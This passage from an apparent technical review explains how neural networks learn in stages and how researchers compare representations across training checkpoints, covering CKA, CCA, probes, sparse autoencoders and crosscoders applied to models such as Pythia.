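The comparison depends heavily on whitening. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* gives the learning speeds for a more general case. The speed still depends on the input-output correlations in a network with a hidden layer, but it depends on the correlations among the inputs in a network without one. A network with no hidden layer can therefore learn one mode well before another if the inputs vary more along the first, so modes appearing one after another isn't enough to show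 that depth caused the sequence. The slow start of each S-shaped curve is better evidence, because the shallow network's curves rise fastest at the beginning.

The assumption about starting weights is easier to relax. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues derived exact solutions for networks whose starting weights encode prior knowledge.

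Linearity is the biggest restriction. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom in physics, a solvable case that builds intuition for harder ones. The early evidence that this intuition carries over to nonlinear networks came from simulations. The paths that Saxe and colleagues calculated for hierarchical data look much like those of the nonlinear Rumelhart network. In their 2013 work, they also found similar learning curves in a simulated network with tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped activation function, but they cautioned that the match probably depends on the problem.

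### From saddle to saddle in nonlinear networks

Later theory describes staged learning using *saddle points*. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, so learning stalls, but the loss would fall if the weights moved in the right direction. A linear network is at a saddle point when all its weights are zero. After it learns the strongest mode, it passes near another saddle point, where that mode is fully learned and the rest are close to zero. Training that moves from one saddle point to the next in this way has *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, and its loss curve alternates between plateaus and sudden drops.

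Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended this account beyond linear networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They proved that wherever a narrow network would stop learning because its gradient is zero, a wider network of the same type has a corresponding point with zero gradient. They also showed that two units with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical, so the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. Each stage then adds one or a few effective units. Each added unit is another mode in a linear network, another bend in the function in a ReLU network (whose units output zero for negative inputs), or another head in an attention layer.

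The proofs about stopping points cover deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only certain two-layer networks. For deeper ones, Zhang and colleagues rely on simulations and conjecture. Other proofs are similarly limited:

- Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, proved sequential learning for a class of functions in two-layer nonlinear networks, with Gaussian inputs and some technical conditions on training.
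- Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that the best direction for leaving the first saddle is increasingly dominated by a single mode in deeper layers. By layer 16, the largest singular value is at least twice the next.
- Rawal and DeWeese calculated how long deep networks with smooth activations take to leave the first saddle. With four layers starting at a small scale, making that scale ten times smaller makes the wait about a hundred times longer. After they fitted one constant, their simulations closely matched the predictions at other starting scales.

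None of these results covers a whole training run in a deep nonlinear network, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists doing so as an open problem. The results are also far from predicting the stages that researchers report in transformers.

The linear picture also fails in some cases. Zhang and colleagues found that tanh networks first grow a single mode, as linear networks do, but probably don't generally go on to pass through a sequence of saddles. The similarity of the curves in the 2013 simulation may therefore be due largely to its training data. Rawal and DeWeese found that a network with only one output can start learning several nonlinear features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle. The number of features in a task therefore doesn't predict the number of stages, because the network is almost linear near the origin, and with one output it has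 only one linear direction to learn, however many features contribute to it.

Even when a loss curve shows stages, it doesn't show what caused them. Zhang and colleagues compared linear networks with linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax. The linear networks learned in stages because some modes in the data were stronger than others. In the attention model, the heads started with slightly different random weights, and the leading head grew fastest. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau after the first in the linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Adding units made little difference to the linear networks, while adding heads made the attention model learn faster.

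A smooth loss curve can also result from different kinds of learning. Large random starting weights usually remove the stages. But Zhang and colleagues also started a linear network with large weights that already had about the right number of effective units, and its loss fell quickly with no plateau. This network learned the same kind of compact solution as the networks that went through stages, even though many researchers take such a curve as a sign that a network's hidden representations have barely changed.

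## How can representations from two checkpoints be compared?

A residual stream can rotate without changing a model's behaviour, so subtracting one checkpoint's activations from another's may show a large change where nothing important has changed. Researchers therefore have to work out how directions at one checkpoint match directions at the other, which is called the *correspondence problem*.

A direct comparison can fail badly, for example, if a layer has two units and its representations of four items rotate by 90 degrees between two checkpoints.

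| Item | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Salmon | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |
| Oak | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| Rose | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) |

*Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two vectors, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The robin's two vectors have a dot product of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0, and the same is true of the other three items. A probe from the earlier checkpoint, the rule "animal if the first number is positive", classifies all four items correctly there but only two at the later checkpoint, which is no better than chance. However, the second number separates animals from plants just as cleanly at the later checkpoint. The distances between items also stay the same. At both checkpoints, the robin is 2 from the salmon and 6 from the oak.

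### Comparing the similarities among inputs

One way to compare two checkpoints is to measure the distances between the representations of different inputs at each checkpoint, then correlate the two sets of distances. The same method works for separate networks. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* used it on small transformers with the same architecture, one trained to predict the next token and another to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The correlation between their distances was only about 0.08 in each hidden layer.

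*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) follows the same principle with dot products in place of distances. Let X hold the activations at one checkpoint, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the activations at the other. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare neural networks. The numerator equals the result of multiplying the matching entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and adding up the products. These two tables contain the dot products between every pair of inputs. A rotation turns Y into YU, where UUᵀ is the identity matrix, so YYᵀ becomes YUUᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ and the score stays the same. In the example, the numerator is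 36² + 4² = 1,312 and each factor of the denominator is √1,312, so CKA is exactly 1 even though every cosine similarity is 0.

### Should a measure ignore stretching?

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation of a layer, including one that stretches some directions more than others. The rationale is that the next layer can undo such a transformation. CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this, requiring each new pair of sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier pairs.

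Before running CCA, *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) applies singular value decomposition to each layer and keeps only enough directions to account for 99% of the variance, because many of the remaining directions are mostly noise. It then runs CCA on the directions it kept and averages the correlations.

Stretching a representation along one dimension does not change its CCA score. Suppose the second number of every item at the earlier checkpoint triples, so that the robin becomes (3, 3) and the salmon (3, −3). The robin was much closer to the salmon than to the oak, but it is now equally far from both. CCA still gives a perfect score of 1, while CKA falls to 0.78. In the linear networks of the previous section, a weak mode catches up with a strong one in the same way, so a researcher who relied on CCA could miss much of progressive differentiation.

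Kornblith and colleagues argue that similarity measures should not ignore stretching, partly because the directions that vary most tend to be similar across networks trained from different starting weights. They also proved that any measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations gives every full-rank representation the same score when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. For example, such a measure could not distinguish between full-rank representations from a layer with 4,096 units using a few hundred test sentences.

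To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, while SVCCA did so 9.9% or 15.1% of the time, depending on how it combined the correlations. The gap was far smaller for transformers, where every measure did better than chance and one form of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. The image result is therefore only a weak reason to prefer CKA for a language model.

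Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of the CCA correlations with the final network were still changing well after performance had levelled off. Directions that stabilised early stayed stable, while the others kept drifting. Morcos and colleagues took the drifting directions to be noise that lowers an unweighted average. Their *projection-weighted* CCA instead uses the weighted average Σ αᵢρᵢ, where ρᵢ is the correlation for the i-th pair and αᵢ reflects how much of the original layer's activity that direction accounts for. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score.

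### Do lower layers settle first?

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare every layer during training with every layer of the finished network. They trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In both networks, the layers near the input generally approached their final form first, although the very top layers were an exception.

They then tried *freeze training*, which stops updating lower layers earlier in training than higher ones. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. These results support the idea that later changes to the lower layers were unnecessary, at least for this task, more strongly than the similarity plots do.

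A layer's similarity to its final checkpoint always ends at 1, so a plot of it can't show how much the layer changed during training unless it includes the untrained network. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found high CKA between the early layers of trained and untrained image networks, even though their filters looked completely different. When measured with CKA, a lower layer may therefore seem to settle early partly because its score starts high.

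The order in which layers settled also varied between language models. Raghu and colleagues found that lower layers settled faster in a five-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and found that the upper layer settled slightly before the lower one. They thought their much larger training set might explain the difference.

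Saphra and Lopez also used SVCCA to study when particular kinds of information appear. They trained separate networks to predict the next word's part of speech, semantic class or topic, then compared the language model with each of these networks after every epoch. The recurrent layers were most similar to the part-of-speech network, while similarity to the topic network was lowest and took longest to stabilise.

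Two controls help interpret these scores. Two language models with different starting weights reached a similarity of only about 0.64, so a score of 0.5 was close to the practical maximum. Networks trained on shuffled labels also had some similarity to the language model, and for topic they scored higher than the network trained on the real labels. A low but positive score for topic was therefore not evidence that the language model represented topic.

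### How CKA can mislead

Davari and colleagues proved that moving a subset of the inputs far enough in one direction can make CKA very low, even if nothing else changes. In one test, they created two clouds of 10,000 points each in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cloud away from the other. The distances within each cloud stayed the same, but CKA quickly dropped below 0.2.

One experiment took a trained image network's activations for 10,000 images and moved some of them in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. CKA fell to almost 0, although a single linear classifier could still label both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image had the same effect, but it had to be moved much further. A drop in CKA between two checkpoints can therefore come from a few unusual inputs, and recomputing the score without the most extreme ones helps check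 for this.

High scores can be just as misleading. Davari and colleagues retrained an image network to keep its outputs the same while changing the CKA between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they made all the layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% after they made them as different as possible. They could also make the table of scores resemble a carrot or a Christmas tree. Ordinary training doesn't aim for such results, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. But the experiment shows that we can learn little about what a network can do from a CKA score alone.

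CKA is also unreliable with too few inputs, although it doesn't fail as completely as CCA. In a very wide layer, random vectors are all nearly the same distance apart, so two unrelated layers can look alike. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias. A simple check is to shuffle the order of the inputs at one checkpoint and see how far the score falls.

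### Training a new probe at each checkpoint

Training a new probe at every checkpoint avoids the problem caused by the rotation. In the four-item example, the new probe would learn to use the second coordinate and score 100% again.

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to RoBERTa, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. They repeated its training for one million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints, with extra ones in the first 12,800 steps. At each checkpoint they trained linear probes for properties such as parts of speech and grammatical relations. On average, 97% of the total improvement in probe performance came within the first 20% of training.

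Scores on tests of facts and common sense improved more slowly, and most took over half of training to reach 97% of their best value. Scores on many reasoning tests improved little. On one of these tests, which asks for words such as "never" or "always", the model did best before any training. Without a score from the untrained network, the model would have seemed to lose an ability during training.

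The comparison between grammar and facts is not fully direct, because Liu and colleagues tested facts, common sense and reasoning through the model's own answers, without training a classifier on its hidden representations. The gap between probes and answers in Pythia showed that a probe can read information from a model's representations long before the model uses it. The slower curves therefore show when RoBERTa could answer correctly, but its representations may have contained some of the facts earlier. The evidence for grammar is firmer, because Liu and colleagues tested it both ways and usually found fast learning with either method.

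In Saphra and Lopez's LSTM, by contrast, the accuracy of newly trained probes barely changed while the language model improved. They concluded that probes were ineffective for studying learning. They suggest this is partly because a probe can memorise the most common label for each word, which works well since many words nearly always have the same part of speech. Their first checkpoint may also have come too late. Given their batch size and sequence length, the first epoch took about 160,000 steps, so any rapid early rise would have been over before the first measurement. Liu and colleagues could see the rise because they had much earlier checkpoints, and they guarded against memorisation by also training probes on a random vector for each word.

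The linear probes took a weighted mixture of all the model's layers as input and learned the weights during training. Information could therefore move between layers without changing the curve. To find where a property is encoded, a researcher needs a separate probe for each layer.

### Three phases in the spectrum

Another approach is to summarise the shape of each checkpoint's representations and compare the summaries. *Spectral measures* do this using the amount of variance along each principal direction, which rotation doesn't affect. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, then

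RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The result is roughly the number of directions the representations use. In the four-item example, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so RankMe is about 1.4 both before and after the rotation. Stretching the weaker direction until the two are equal raises it to 2. But RankMe doesn't measure which inputs are close together or what the directions encode, so two networks with unrelated representations can have the same score.

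Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used RankMe on Pythia and on OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They ran web text through each checkpoint and recorded the final layer's representation of the last token. The loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe fell, rose and fell again:

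- In the "warmup" phase, the representations quickly collapsed onto a few directions while the learning rate was still rising.
- In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the number of directions in use grew two to three times.
- In the "compression-seeking" phase, the variance became concentrated in fewer directions again.

The same pattern appeared in the intermediate layers and in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It also held when Li and colleagues changed the number of inputs, their length or the dataset.

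To connect the phases with behaviour, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's probabilities with those of a simple lookup model, which finds the longest match for the preceding words in the training data and bases its probabilities on what came next. Agreement between the two peaked late in the expansion phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during compression. The researchers suggest that models first learn short word sequences and then learn to use longer contexts, but describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

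Their simplified model, a linear network that learned to sort inputs into classes, went through all three phases. Compression occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the network had fewer dimensions than classes. A language model meets both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden layer. But the simplified model had no long contexts to learn, so compression alone isn't evidence that a language model has started to use them.

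An ablation in the same work raises a problem for distances and CKA, which give the most weight to directions with high variance. Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from the representations of a Pythia model with one billion parameters, and its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, went from 0.838 to 0.849. Keeping only those ten directions reduced accuracy to 0.225, about the level of guessing among four answers. The directions that dominate CKA were therefore the least necessary for this test. Results can be quite different for image networks, where Raghu and colleagues found that 25 of 512 SVCCA directions gave almost full accuracy on CIFAR-10.

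The number and timing of phases also depend on what a researcher measures. *Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with about seven billion parameters each. At each of 18 to 28 checkpoints per model, the researchers fitted new linear maps from the model's activations to the brain activity of people watching films. They also tracked probe results and test scores, and again found three phases. But the last phase began after about 300 billion tokens, the length of Pythia's entire training run. Pythia had already gone through all three of Li and colleagues' phases by then, so the two studies probably found different phases.

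### Choosing inputs, checkpoints and controls

A comparison needs enough inputs for the measure used, and those inputs must suit the network. Li and colleagues needed about 10,000 samples for their spectral measures. Nakagi and colleagues saw their three phases only in languages that a model had learned well, which were English and Japanese for the bilingual LLM-jp and only English for the two OLMo models. Had they tested the OLMo models only in Japanese, they might have concluded that the phases didn't exist.

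Checkpoints from early in training aren't always available. Of the models in Nakagi and colleagues' study, only LLM-jp had public checkpoints from before the first billion tokens. Pythia's first eleven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 512, cover almost exactly that period. Researchers can also match checkpoints by performance to compare networks that learn at different speeds. The researchers who trained small transformers on an artificial language did this to compare the models with human learners, choosing four checkpoints that divided each model's improvement into similar stages.

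The same researchers also used an untrained transformer as a control. When they tested whether the trained models' distances predicted patterns of brain activity, they included the untrained model's distances in the same regression, so that any match that came only from the inputs or the architecture would not be attributed to training.

### Public checkpoints and repeated seeds

Research on large models depends on a few public collections of checkpoints.

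| Collection | Models | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 runs of BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words | Comparing seeds, with 28 intermediate checkpoints for five of the runs |
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Comparing sizes at 154 checkpoints, including the untrained model |
| PolyPythias | Five smaller Pythia sizes, with ten seeds each | Comparing whole trajectories across seeds |
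| OLMo-2 | 1 to 13 billion parameters | Following much longer training, of about 4 trillion tokens |
| LLM-jp | About 7 billion parameters, trained on Japanese and English | Comparing languages, with checkpoints from before the first billion tokens |

The Allen Institute for AI also published intermediate checkpoints with Olmo 3, which it released in November 2025.

*PolyPythias* (2025) is the most useful of these for checking whether a trajectory is typical. It added 45 training runs to the original suite and compared test performance, hidden representations and weight changes across seeds. Training was largely stable, with some exceptions. The new seeds change the order of the training data as well as the starting weights, so the agreement between runs doesn't depend on training them on the same text at the same step. However, the largest of these models has only 410 million parameters,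 and nobody has published a similar set of repeated runs for models with many billions.

Different runs can build different representations even when their trajectories are similar. The similarity between Saphra and Lopez's two language models never exceeded 0.64, and the layers that contained the most important attention heads varied between Pythia seeds. A single run can therefore indicate fairly well when a summary such as probe accuracy rises, unless that run is one of the exceptions, but it doesn't reliably show which layer or direction is responsible.

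## How can a single feature be followed from its first appearance?

To find out when a particular feature first appeared, including one nobody expected, researchers usually start with a sparse autoencoder, because CKA and RankMe summarise a whole layer and probes require labels.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer, which learns to reproduce the activations of a larger network. Given an activation vector x, it calculates how active each feature i is and then rebuilds x from the active features:

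fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here wᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The *decoder vector* dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction. The training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the features, so the autoencoder does best when only a few are active on any input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually fix each decoder vector at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors. After training, they read the inputs on which a feature is most active and label it accordingly, for example as "plural nouns".

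Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder at step 5,000 and another at step 50,000. The numbering of features is arbitrary, so feature 212 in the first has no connection with feature 212 in the second. Matching features by the angle between their decoder vectors fails if the residual stream has rotated between the two steps. The two sets of features would differ even if the network had not changed. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds often have fewer than half their features in common. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. A feature found at step 50,000 with no match at step 5,000 may therefore be new, or it may have rotated, or the first autoencoder may have missed it.

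### Starting from the previous autoencoder

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) reduce the second source of mismatch with a method called SAE-Track. They train an autoencoder from random weights on the first checkpoint. They then copy its weights, train the copy briefly on the next checkpoint, and repeat this to the end of the run. Each feature keeps its number, and its decoder vector changes only in response to the new activations. The method also saves computation. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first autoencoder needed 300 million tokens and each later one at most 15 million.

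The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that one training step moves them by at most ηLG, where η is the learning rate, G is the largest possible gradient, and L limits how much a change in the weights can change the activations. But after the early checkpoints, they used only every fifth one, which left 5,000 steps between checkpoints and made the bound 5,000 times larger. The theorem therefore makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that a feature stays the same feature from one checkpoint to the next.

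One example from Xu and colleagues is feature 20242 in layer 4, which responds to the word "firm". They print six of the phrases that activated it in each of three periods.

| Training step | "Firm" as a company | "Firm" as solid or resolute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5,000 to 11,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 143,000 | 6 | 0 |

Before training, the feature responded to the word "firm" in either sense, as in "issued a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". Halfway through the change, it still responded to a phrase about a firm mattress. At the end, all six phrases were about businesses, most of them law firms. An autoencoder trained only on the final checkpoint would show a feature for companies but would not reveal that it had started as a detector for the word. Six phrases are too few to date the change precisely, and Xu and colleagues say only that features for ambiguous words sometimes narrow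 in this way.

To measure formation more generally, they took the 25 inputs that most activated a feature at the final checkpoint and went back through training with the same inputs. At each checkpoint they calculated

M(t) = average similarity among the 25 activation vectors − average similarity among random ones.

M was usually high from the start for features tied to a single word, but it started lower and rose gradually for features that respond to a concept, such as user authentication. Many decoder vectors kept changing direction after the feature's meaning had stabilized. Because the 25 inputs come from the final checkpoint, M can't reveal a feature that formed and later disappeared.

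Copying the weights may itself create the continuity that the method measures. To test this, Xu and colleagues ran the procedure backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, and the curves had the same overall shape. The results therefore probably don't depend on the direction of copying, but copying could still add some continuity in both directions. Xu and colleagues also found that some features kept the same number but changed meaning, so a researcher has to reread the top inputs at each checkpoint before treating features with the same number as the same feature.

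### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same text through every checkpoint t and recorded the activations aₜ(x) for each token. Each checkpoint has its own encoder weights Eₜ, but the crosscoder adds up their outputs to get a single list of feature activations:

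f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

The function σ sets weak activations to zero. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

âₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + cₜ

If dᵢₜ is the decoder vector of feature i at checkpoint t, the loss is

L = Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢₜ‖),

where Ω is a function that penalises activity. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, the penalty pushes its decoder vector there towards zero. The length ‖dᵢₜ‖, plotted against t, therefore serves as the feature's growth curve.

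A crosscoder identifies a feature by the inputs that activate it, whatever its direction. In the previous section's example, a two-unit layer rotated by 90 degrees between checkpoints. A feature active on the robin and the salmon could have the decoder vector (3, 0) at the earlier checkpoint and (0, 3) at the later one. Because these vectors are at right angles, someone comparing directions would conclude that one animal feature had replaced another. The crosscoder treats them as one feature whose decoder vector changed direction but not length.

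The encoder also has access to every checkpoint at once. It may detect a plural noun mainly from the final network's activations, and the decoder for an early checkpoint then shows whether that information helps to rebuild the early activations. A long decoder vector therefore means that the early representation varied with the property, but not necessarily that the early network used it. To check the decoder lengths, Ge and colleagues trained a probe at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. Across checkpoints, probe error had an average correlation of −0.867 with decoder length, so features with longer vectors were generally easier to read. The crosscoder in this check had 6,144 features, far fewer than those used for their main results.

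### When features formed in Pythia

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features for the small model (128 per dimension of the layer) and 32,768 for the large one.

Most features followed one of two courses. Some existed in the untrained network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various times afterwards. Once formed, most of these lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Some rose abruptly and others gradually. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also applied sparse autoencoders across checkpoints and reported that semantic categories appeared at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

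More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the time of the peak, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Timing differed more clearly between kinds of feature that simple rules could identify. In the larger model, features that depend on the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while most features for repeated sequences appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Barez and colleagues also cite work on bilingual models by Inaba and colleagues (2025) as evidence that token-level features form before cross-lingual ones.

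The loss falls fastest before most features have formed, so Ge and colleagues asked what the network learns in that period. They compared its predictions with the actual frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of tokens. The predictions matched both early in training, and the loss approached the lowest value possible for a model that knew only those frequencies. They call this period the *statistical learning phase* and the next one the *feature learning phase*.

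For evidence of the second phase, they calculated how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and two identical features score ½ each. The total score across all features fell and then rose around the turning point, ending at about 70% of the available dimensions in the small model. Ge and colleagues suggest that the network compresses its initial features to make room for new ones.

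The turning point seems robust. It also appeared in two more seeds of the small model, in a GPT-2 model, with different text, and with half the checkpoints. Its exact timing in Pythia is less certain because the public checkpoints around step 1,000 are far apart. The explanation is even less certain. The models learn token frequencies before they form features, but nobody has shown that the first must finish before the second can start.

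### Which features affect the answers?

A feature can form without affecting any answer, so Ge and colleagues estimated how much each one contributed to three simple tasks. One was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The teachers near the desk". For each sentence x they made a version x̃ with singular and plural swapped, and scored each feature by

[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)] × ∂m/∂fᵢ,

where m is the model's preference for the right verb and the second factor is how quickly m changes with the feature. To make this estimate more reliable, they averaged the second factor over ten points between the two versions.

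Two features for plural nouns, 18341 and 47045, emerged first. Feature 68813, which marks compound subjects and phrases like "near the desk", came next, followed by 50159 and 69636, which mark where such phrases end. Each of these last three features was the most important at a different time, so the network kept changing how it solved the task.

Removing a few tens of the top features disrupted the model's answers, and keeping only those features usually preserved them. Random features had far less effect. The exception was a task in which the model has to work out who receives an object. Removing the top features damaged performance on this task, but keeping only those features did not restore it, so the method had found only part of what the model needed.

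Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints and chose them by behaviour. They plotted accuracy on subject–verb agreement alongside the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints, and looked for points where either changed sharply. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000, by their count of 2 million tokens per step). Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between the first and third of these checkpoints. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, and did the same for OLMo and for BLOOM, a multilingual model.

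To measure a feature's effect at checkpoint c, they started from m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb). The *indirect effect* IE is the value of m with the feature set to zero, minus its value with the feature intact. It is positive if the feature was helping. In practice they estimated it from gradients, which they acknowledge doesn't strictly guarantee a causal relationship. The *Relative Indirect Effect* is each checkpoint's share of the total:

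RelIEᵢ(c) = |IEᵢ(c)| / Σₖ |IEᵢ(k)|,

where k runs over the checkpoints in the crosscoder. If a feature has effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, its shares are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The next table gives some of the published shares, for Pythia at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and for BLOOM at 6, 55 and 341 billion.

| Feature | Responds to | Shares | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | Emerges late |
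| Pythia 10523 | Plural nouns for people | 0.02, 0.68, 0.30 | Emerges, then weakens relative to its peak |
| BLOOM 12140 | Relative pronouns in several languages | 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 | Persists |
| Pythia 1067 | The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53, 0.33, 0.15 | Fades |
| BLOOM 3672 | Ellipses, question marks and exclamation marks | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | Vanishes |
| Pythia 3852 | The word fragment "man" | 0.52, 0.01, 0.46 | Drops out and returns |

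The features generally shifted from word fragments to grammatical categories, and this shift continued after accuracy had levelled off. This fits the timing Ge and colleagues found, since the word-fragment features were already useful at step 512, before the turning point. By the end of training, BLOOM relied on more of the same features for different languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet.

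These shares describe a feature's role in one task. When BLOOM 3672 "vanishes", it no longer affects agreement, but the network may still represent punctuation. The formula also discards the size and sign of the effects. A feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another would appear to persist, as would one whose effect was always tiny. Bayazit and colleagues limit the problem of tiny effects by examining the features with the largest effects.

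### When a new feature is not new

A crosscoder can make a feature look new at a checkpoint when it already existed earlier. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways an L1 penalty causes this error. They compared a base model with its chat version, but the same reasoning applies to two checkpoints from pretraining.

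They call the first problem *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has activation 1 on some input and contributes a vector of length a to a checkpoint's activations. If the crosscoder gives it a decoder vector of length n in the right direction, the loss from this feature is

(a − n)² + λn,

which is smallest at n = a − λ/2, or at n = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 2 late in training gets a decoder vector of length 1.8. A contribution of 0.2 early in training gets one of length 0. The feature was present at both checkpoints, but the crosscoder shows it only at the later one.

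In the second problem, *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one concept with different features at different checkpoints. The L1 penalty can be the same either way, so nothing in the loss favours a single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, each supposedly specific to a different model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both problems, they take a supposedly new feature and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the older model's activations:

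β_old = argmin_β Σₓ ‖β f(x) d_new − a_old(x)‖²

They calculate β_new the same way and divide β_old by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means it was already there. Repeating the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the part it did rebuild reveals decoupling. In a standard crosscoder for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, most of the 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model failed these tests.

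To fix this, Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. Stronger features can still displace a weaker one, but nothing directly shortens its decoder vector. With BatchTopK, most of the features that seemed unique to the chat model passed the tests. Minder and colleagues also added features from the chat model to the base model's activations and measured how far this closed the gap between the two models' predictions. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the same ranking did not identify which features closed more of the gap.

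The loss that Bayazit and colleagues give includes this L1 penalty. Using indirect effects doesn't avoid the problem, because removing a feature whose decoder vector has shrunk to zero changes nothing, so its indirect effect is also zero. Ge and colleagues penalize strong activations less, but their penalty still acts much like L1 on weak ones. Their probe check is reassuring, because a probe should have easily read a feature that was present but hidden, despite its short decoder vector. Even so, a feature's first appearance in either study is best taken as the latest date by which it had formed.

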